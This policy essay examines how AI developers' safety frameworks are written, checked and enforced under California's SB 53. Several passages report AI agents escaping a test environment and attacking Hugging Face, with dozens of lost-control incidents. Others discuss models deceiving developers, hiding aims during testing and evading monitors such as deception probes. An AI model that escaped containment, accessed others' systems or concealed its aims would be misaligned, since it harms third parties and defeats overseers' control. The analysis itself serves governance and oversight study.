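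In July 2026, in the most serious incident of SB 53's first year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The incidents that companies have to report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

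When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it used older, more general laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general alleged a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of that law by each defendant, a small fraction of the maximum penalty under SB 53.

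The EU has more influence over what a framework contains. Developers of the most capable models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce risks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code requires them to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four, although the company's Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation as a separate category. Companies that choose not to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the duties in the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

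New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor could confirm from dated records that a developer had tested its models every three months. If the developer had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor would have to judge how much risk is acceptable or defer to the company. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 policy by having its roughly yearly outside reviews check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

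## Attempts by outsiders to check AI developers against their own frameworks

The audits in Illinois do not start until 2028, so for now journalists and campaigners do much of the public checking. The most persistent is the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. It has no right to see companies' records, so it works from what they publish, such as the system cards OpenAI releases with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

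### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

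OpenAI used three tests: professional-level hacking competitions, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it had no definitive evidence that the model met that level. It applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model did.

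The dispute was over what the rating required. The framework lists safeguards for models rated High, including some against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

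In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

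Outsiders can judge this reading because the text is published. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reviewed the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Agreement among three critics is weaker evidence than the random sample of readers that Diver proposed for testing how clear a requirement is. However, in the statements Nolan quotes, OpenAI did not name any outside reader who shared its interpretation.

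It is much harder to check whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown it in proxy tests, which measure something related, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't disprove it.

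OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cyberattacks because it could not rule out that level of capability, but excused the model from the safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyberattacks, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

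The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the wording before the release. SB 53 requires companies to publish and explain material changes, so it matters whether "in conjunction with" changed the framework or explained what it had always meant. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and nobody with authority has publicly ruled on either question.

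### Whether an internal model had reached Critical

Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Critics asked whether the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold, which would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development.

A model meets the definition if it can independently find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

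Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, collected several readings. Calvin thought the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said it would meet the threshold on a plain reading, since it had operated independently for a weekend. But he noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for argument, because the flaws the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

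An attack on one company also cannot show that a model could do the same to many others. The second route to Critical needs only one target, but reviewers would have to agree that Hugging Face was well defended, that the strategy was new and that the models had received only a general goal. OpenAI had the test instructions and the logs, so it was in a far better position than its critics to judge these points.

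OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. It later named Astra as its first Critical model, so unless Astra was the unreleased model from July, OpenAI must have either rated that model below Critical or left it unrated.

The attack also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High for cyberattacks, and the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to be the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The framework calls for them when a company uses a High model heavily for internal research, so a full answer depends on how OpenAI used these models and what protections it had. The July attack is not evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

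It is also unclear whether the promise to halt had legal force. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. In between, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and SB 53 may no longer cover the promise to halt unless that document contains a similar promise.

### The missing risk tiers

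In September the Midas Project made a complaint that needed no inside information. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards the company has to apply. The categories match the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which include harmful manipulation and loss of control.

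OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. None of the three system cards had a section on any of the four categories or mentioned the tiers, as anyone could confirm by reading them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. On this view, the ratings it did publish under that framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks, may already serve the same purpose as the tiers.

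This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which both frameworks cover. It is weaker for manipulation, which only the newer document treats separately, and weakest for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, and OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

OpenAI could also argue that it had assigned the tiers internally and had never promised to publish them, so only the company would have the evidence. This argument would probably not help much, because SB 53 requires large developers, when they release a new model, to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks.

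The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1m per violation, so three releases without tiers could bring a penalty of $3m, or $12m if each missing category counts separately. Gallagher doubts that penalties of $1m deter a company valued at $730bn. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own framework might hurt the company more, by damaging its reputation, than either fine.

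### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Both dates were public, so nobody disputed the delay. Google argued that the model was still experimental and that documentation would come with the full release. Critics answered that people were already using it. The dispute mostly subsided after Google published the card, although some critics thought the first version lacked detail.

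In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

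A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Deep Think's extra computing time could explain some of the difference in scores, so outsiders cannot identify the model from the scores alone. Whether a change is "material" is a matter of judgment, though few reviewers would call a score nearly three times as high immaterial. The unresolved question was which model Deep Think had been running on, a fact that only Google could confirm.

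xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear bright line on honesty. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 per cent. xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater risk when the model carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

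A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. This raises the suspicion that xAI aimed to land just under the limit, as with a lease that came out just below the old 90 per cent threshold, but a single result is not evidence that it did.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that needed its third tier of protection. The standard no longer covered theft by insiders with extensive access to the systems that handle model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that tier. Critics suspected that the company could not have met the earlier standard in time. After the change, it could release the model without breaching the standard. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see what Anthropic removed, but they cannot test the critics' suspicion, because it depends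 on the state of the company's internal security that month.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand evidence that campaigners cannot. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over the cyberattacks.

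The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI itself had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed attacks.

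The subpoena did not solve the problem of access. According to the complaint, OpenAI had supplied only a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It relies on OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Both laws are broad principles, and Bonta is using them much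 as the FSA used its Principles against Barclays over LIBOR, where no specific rule covered the conduct.

The complaint's caption, which lists the laws the state is suing under, does not include SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but IBTimes UK's summary mentions no breach of SB 53.

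Press reports of the suit do not explain why Bonta did not charge OpenAI with breaking its framework, even though he alleges that it broke its internal policies. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, but that explains only why he did not charge OpenAI with failing to report the attack. One plausible reason is that he would have had to identify a specific promise in the framework that SB 53 covers and prove that OpenAI had broken it. Another is that SB 53 mainly provides for fines, while Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. His office has not confirmed either reason in the published accounts of the case.

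If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties he is seeking would total $400,000, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer who received a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

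If other labs have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's public statements about those precautions were accurate. Reuters reports that OpenAI published a policy on 16 September promising to disclose such incidents even when their significance was uncertain. It also reports that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

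### Dates and documents compared with judgments

Outsiders found it easier to establish the facts when a promise involved a date, a number or a published document, but the facts did not necessarily settle the dispute.

| Promise | What outsiders could see | What remained in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High models | The framework and the system card | Whether the model also needed long-range autonomy, and whether it had it | No public ruling |
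| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | One attack and accounts of it | Whether the model met the definition | OpenAI did not answer |
| OpenAI: risk tiers for each new model | System cards without tiers | Whether ratings under another framework were enough | OpenAI says it complied |
| Google: a report on each significant release | The gap between the two dates | Whether an experimental version counted | Google published the report weeks later |
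| Google: new tests after a material improvement | Test scores | Which model Deep Think used | Google says it ran further tests |
| xAI: no deployment above 50 per cent on MASK | A score of 71.9 per cent | Whether the limit covered coding models | xAI released the model |

When outsiders could see that a developer had missed a date, exceeded a number or left out a document, the developer usually argued that the promise did not apply. Google relied on the word "experimental", xAI relied on the model's purpose, and OpenAI pointed to a different framework. An independent adjudicator could probably settle each of these arguments in a day, because they are about published text. Deciding whether an OpenAI model had reached Critical would take much longer and require access to the company's logs and tests, and experts might still disagree.

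The FSA and the tribunal adjudicated for British banks, but nobody had that job for AI developers. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a company releases a model. Of the six promises in the table, only the one concerning Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly ended with the developer doing what its critics had asked, though Google did not accept that it had been late.

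The comparison probably makes precise promises look more troublesome than they are. Most of these complaints came from the Midas Project, which can only find breaches that are visible from outside. If a company quietly stretched a judgment about its model's abilities, its system card would not show it. The small number of disputes over judgments may therefore reflect a lack of evidence more than good compliance.

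According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to slow down. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The tax practitioners in the Cuccia experiments responded to a numerical threshold in much the same way.

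A promise that is easy to check may also require very little. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on its compliance framework for SB 53, because the framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI does attach safeguards to its tiers, so when a tier is missing, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards the company must apply.

California's suit could give a court access to the internal records that these disputes lacked, including test logs and the reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions. But the state can win on nuisance or misleading statements without proving what the Preparedness Framework means, so the court may never have to decide whether the model that attacked Hugging Face had reached Critical.

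## Which form of standard suits AI safety frameworks

California could prevent some of these disputes by making developers write more precise promises, or it could leave the promises general and give someone the job of deciding what they mean. Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, such as keeping the risks from frontier systems at an acceptable level. They want regulators and independent third parties to monitor compliance closely, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile build up staff who can judge whether developers are complying. Schuett and colleagues expect most requirements to turn gradually into rules as good practice becomes established.

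Regulation can also move from rules towards principles. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules but shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that these regulators at first knew more about the technology than the industry did. AI regulators do not have that advantage.

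The form that Schuett and colleagues recommend varies by requirement. They first ask how specific each requirement should be, which depends partly on whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce the risk. They then ask whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail, which depends on who has the expertise and can update the text quickly. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023.

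- For safety frameworks, they thought a law should require a policy and describe its main parts, but should not set the capability thresholds, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities.
- For tests of dangerous capabilities, they also wanted general wording. Testers have to draw out what a model can do through prompts, tools and extra training. The best method differs between models, and the developer's staff usually know it best.
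- For security, they suggested something in between. The right protection depends on technical details, but national security agencies have long experience of defending secrets against foreign states.
- For reporting to governments, they thought rules could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have reasons to withhold it.

SB 53 follows much of this pattern. Each developer decides most of what its framework promises, but the law sets deadlines for reporting. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists these deadlines, which include 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models,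 though they can propose another "reasonable schedule".

However, California adopted the general requirements without the close supervision that was supposed to make them work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

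### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues make seven assumptions, and accept that a more rules-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' interests differ from the public's;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
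- regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The events of 2026 support the assumption that AI risks are poorly understood. SB 53's drafters did not provide for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own tests. But the banking crisis suggests that poor understanding of a risk does not always make principles the better choice. Both the drafters of the Basel capital rules and the supervisors who worked with broader requirements underestimated the danger. Turner's proposed leverage limit was crude, but it did not depend on anyone estimating the risk correctly.

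Safety practices are clearly new, since SaferAI found no developer with a measurable target for how well its safeguards against misuse must work. Yet within weeks of discovering the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote a 30-minute limit for responding to serious alerts, so some practices were ready for precise wording earlier than its framework implied.

Developers have invented important safety techniques, such as training models on human feedback. But when the UK Financial Services Authority's Treating Customers Fairly initiative let firms decide how much was enough, they mostly set targets close to their existing performance. Relying on AI developers' own judgment probably works for inventing safeguards, but not for deciding when those safeguards are good enough.

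Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and xAI made notifying law enforcement optional, so it is hard to dispute that developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues admit that this difference does not settle whether principles or rules are better. A company that would stretch a principle might also cheat on a rule, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests for its diesel cars. In accounting, too, managers found ways around both principles and rules, and they behaved better when they expected a demanding auditor.

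Regulators lack information about AI, as California found when its subpoena to OpenAI produced mainly redacted messages and public material. They also compete with developers for a small group of experts. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published a report on SB 53 in November 2026. Since then, one of the report's writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

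The assumption that regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing rules is the weakest of the seven. It often holds in ordinary cases. An auditor who couldn't draft a goodwill standard can still notice that a company's forecast contradicts what it told its bank. But FSA supervisors failed to notice how unusual Northern Rock's funding was, and Mervyn King doubted that a supervisor could have persuaded banks, after ten years of profits, that they were taking too much risk. AI developers will likewise demand proof from a regulator who calls their safeguards inadequate before any accident has happened.

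Frontier developers can bear legal uncertainty. There are also few of them, each making a handful of major releases a year, so the break-even calculation favours principles over rules. But in 2026 outsiders bore most of the burden of the uncertainty. OpenAI could accept an ambiguous clause about safeguards because it interpreted the clause itself. British banks had more to fear from a vague Principle, since the FSA could interpret it against them.

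### Bright lines or discretion

Precise promises can help competitors restrain themselves. Suppose two developers each promise to delay a dangerous model until its safeguards are "sufficient", and one releases its model early. The other cannot tell whether its rival broke the promise or sincerely judged its safeguards sufficient, and may rush out its own model in response. If both had promised to wait 60 days after their final safety tests, an auditor could check the dates and confirm to each developer that the other had waited.

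With a bright line, a company also has to decide what it will do before it knows which model the decision will delay. If the standard instead says "sufficient", the company has to interpret that word once a model is ready, when billions of dollars may depend on the answer. Kaplow's argument that rules guide conduct better than principles matters most when a breach could kill thousands of people, because a penalty afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

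In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the proposal, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input, and order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

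In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes a cap that would limit how much computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. An inspector could measure computing power fairly easily, but someone would have to decide which work counts as AI research. An AI agent that fixes a fault in the training software might be doing research or routine maintenance, and a company close to its limit would have a reason to call it maintenance.

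Wiblin supports the plan and would go further in places. When he wrote, none of the recommendations was law, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the most demanding state proposals for regulating frontier models have so far made little progress, while more moderate ones have passed.

Developers argue for discretion mainly because their tests are often inconclusive, and a strict threshold may then hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. They also complain that fixed commitments put careful companies at a disadvantage, but this applies much more to voluntary promises than to a law that binds every competitor. A better argument for discretion is that SB 53 penalises broken promises, so requiring precision without setting a minimum standard could produce frameworks that are precise but weak.

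Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly accepted more outside checking, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on their October proposals to California. Anthropic proposed independent assessment of developers' safety claims, published results and risk reports at least every six months. It would also let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once independent checks had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI proposed yearly audits of whether companies follow their published rules, and separate technical assessments of whether the safeguards work. Under both proposals, developers would still choose their own methods but would be less able to judge the results alone.

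### Numbers that go out of date

Accountants used the 90 per cent lease test from 1976 to 2019 and calculated present value in the same way throughout, but tests of AI models change much faster.

A precise capability threshold is hard to check if the test behind it is unreliable at that level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A framework written in early 2026 might have required stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a working week. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, models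 would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, and METR's current tasks could not reliably show when one had crossed the threshold.

Shorter estimates can change too. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That could have lowered a nine-hour estimate to 7.2 hours, below an eight-hour threshold, although the model itself had not changed.

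The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. More efficient training could also let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update it.

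A framework could give each numerical threshold an expiry date and state what happens if the test stops working before then. The cautious choice is to treat a model as above the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. OpenAI did much the same when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyberattacks because it could not rule that level out. However, a developer might then have to apply expensive safeguards to harmless models for months. This gives it a strong reason to fund a better test, but also to accept a bad one that puts its models below the threshold.

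### One commitment written three ways

Suppose a developer has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its filters should block such requests, and its testers measure how often jailbreaks get past them. The developer could write its commitment in any of these forms:

- As a numeric rule: the company will not release the model if more than 1 per cent of the 2,000 attempts in its jailbreak test succeed.
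- As a principle: the company will not release the model unless its safeguards reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level.
- As an objective with a presumptive threshold: the safeguards must stop people without specialist training from getting substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company will presume that they fail if more than 1 per cent of attempts succeed in a test chosen by an outside reviewer. It may release the model above that figure only if it records its reasons beforehand and the reviewer agrees. Below that figure, the reviewer can still decide that the safeguards do not meet the objective.

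The presumptive version resembles the IASB's 30-day presumption for late loan payments, which a bank can rebut. The SEC staff's objectives-oriented standards would also have stated a purpose, but not the percentage.

| Version | Can checkers get the evidence? | Would they reach the same verdict? | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric rule | Only if they can see the test log | Yes, once they have it | Repeat the test, or train the filters on its questions |
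| Principle | Only with broad access to tests, monitoring and expert advice | Often not | Decide what is "acceptable" after seeing the results |
| Presumptive threshold | The reviewer can, and outsiders can if the company publishes the reasons | Yes on the number and dates, less often on the objective | Choose a lenient reviewer, or make exceptions routine |

The numeric rule allows at most 20 successful jailbreaks. Suppose 18 succeed, or 0.9 per cent of attempts, so the company releases the model. If all 18 used the same method, which the testers had tried only 20 times, the company has kept its promise, but anyone who learns that method will get past the filters about nine times in ten.

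The company could also pass by luck. Suppose 1.2 per cent of attempts would succeed in the long run, which is too many. A test of 2,000 independent attempts would produce 24 successes on average, but about 24 per cent of tests would produce 20 or fewer and pass. If the company reruns the test after each small adjustment and stops when it passes, its chance of passing within four runs is 1 − 0.76⁴, or about two in three, even if none of the adjustments helped. The log of the final run would look compliant, so a checker would need to see any failed runs as well.

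Two competent reviewers applying the principle might disagree about the 18 successes. One might think a single reliable method makes the safeguards unacceptable, while the other might trust the company to spot it and ban the accounts that use it. The principle does not determine which view is right, and the company could adopt the second view after learning its score.

The presumptive threshold leaves room for the same disagreement but gives reviewers more to judge by. Because the stated objective is to stop people without specialist training, reviewers can consider how easily such a person could find and use the method. If the company had 24 successes and argued that ten had produced only textbook material, reviewers could read those ten answers and decide whether to accept the exception. The company's reasons would already be on file, as the SEC staff recommended for accounting judgments,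 so it could not invent them after an accident.

This version takes more work per decision, since someone has to choose the test and review the reasons, but a developer makes few releases of this kind. The greater danger is that the 1 per cent figure becomes a safe harbour in practice, much as the old lease percentages stayed in use after the FASB dropped them. A busy reviewer might stop questioning any model that scored 0.9 per cent. Someone other than the developer should appoint the reviewer, because a developer that can replace its reviewer can look for one who rarely objects.

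### Who could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit provides. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The first level is the paper's recommended baseline for frontier AI, and the second is its near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

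In the jailbreak example, a first-level auditor could probably repeat the test on the finished model. To find out that the company had already failed it three times, the auditor would need internal logs, which are more likely to be available at the second level. If the company had deleted the logs, the auditor could be in the same position as Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in the Chewco case.

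Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model and the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. A yearly audit may therefore work well for checking whether a developer kept its records and met its deadlines, but not for checking the strength of its filters. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and may benefit from more auditing, though this does not affect the point about timing.

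Even an auditor with good access may have no method for checking some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of what a model does cannot prove that it has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They consider such tests sufficient for some claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within set limits, but not for the claim that a model does not deceive people.

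Auditors might learn more by looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If ten answers in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe this accurate would flag nearly all ten, along with about 100 honest ones. That would help an investigator decide where to look, but it would not prove that a developer had complied. Probes also need access to the model's weights, which outside checkers usually do not have.

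Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, agreements and policies, and classed SB 53 among those that presume evidence independent checkers cannot currently obtain. They acknowledge that their ratings involve a good deal of judgment. They also distinguish what a law accepts from what anyone can verify. This matters for SB 53 because an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without being able to tell whether the model is safe.

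Their argument supports a rule that a dangerous ability shown in testing should be enough to trigger safeguards, but a model's failure to show one should not by itself excuse the developer from them. OpenAI did not follow such a rule when it assessed the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Payment also creates a conflict of interest. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Accounting has the same problem. Anthropic proposed that a common fund run by the state should pay assessors, rather than developers paying them directly. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have an overseer modelled on the PCAOB.

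California took a smaller step in September 2026 with two laws, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AI auditors must register with the state from January 2029, although a later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. They may not audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The state will also credential independent verification organisations that apply. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability, so they have some reason to buy one and perhaps to look for a lenient one.

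*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic design of SB 53, which follows the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governments face what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma. If they write detailed rules early, they may lock in ineffective ones, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The report identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California has to make.

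This is a good reason to start with precise rules about disclosure, whatever one thinks about safeguards. But the most important evidence of SB 53's first year came from the attack on Hugging Face, which the law did not require OpenAI to report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models.

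### Clause by clause

A framework can combine principles and rules. Clauses that competent checkers could verify from dates and documents can be written as rules now, even while the science of testing is unsettled.

| Clause | Suitable form | What a checker would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the framework and any changes | Rule with a deadline | The old and new texts, and their dates |
| When to test | Rule setting an interval and the events that require a new test | Dated test records |
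| Keeping records | Rule, covering failed and abandoned tests | The logs |
| Who decides, and who can overrule them | Rule naming a person or committee | The signed decision |
| Reporting incidents | Exact deadline, broad definition of an incident | Internal alerts and the reports sent |
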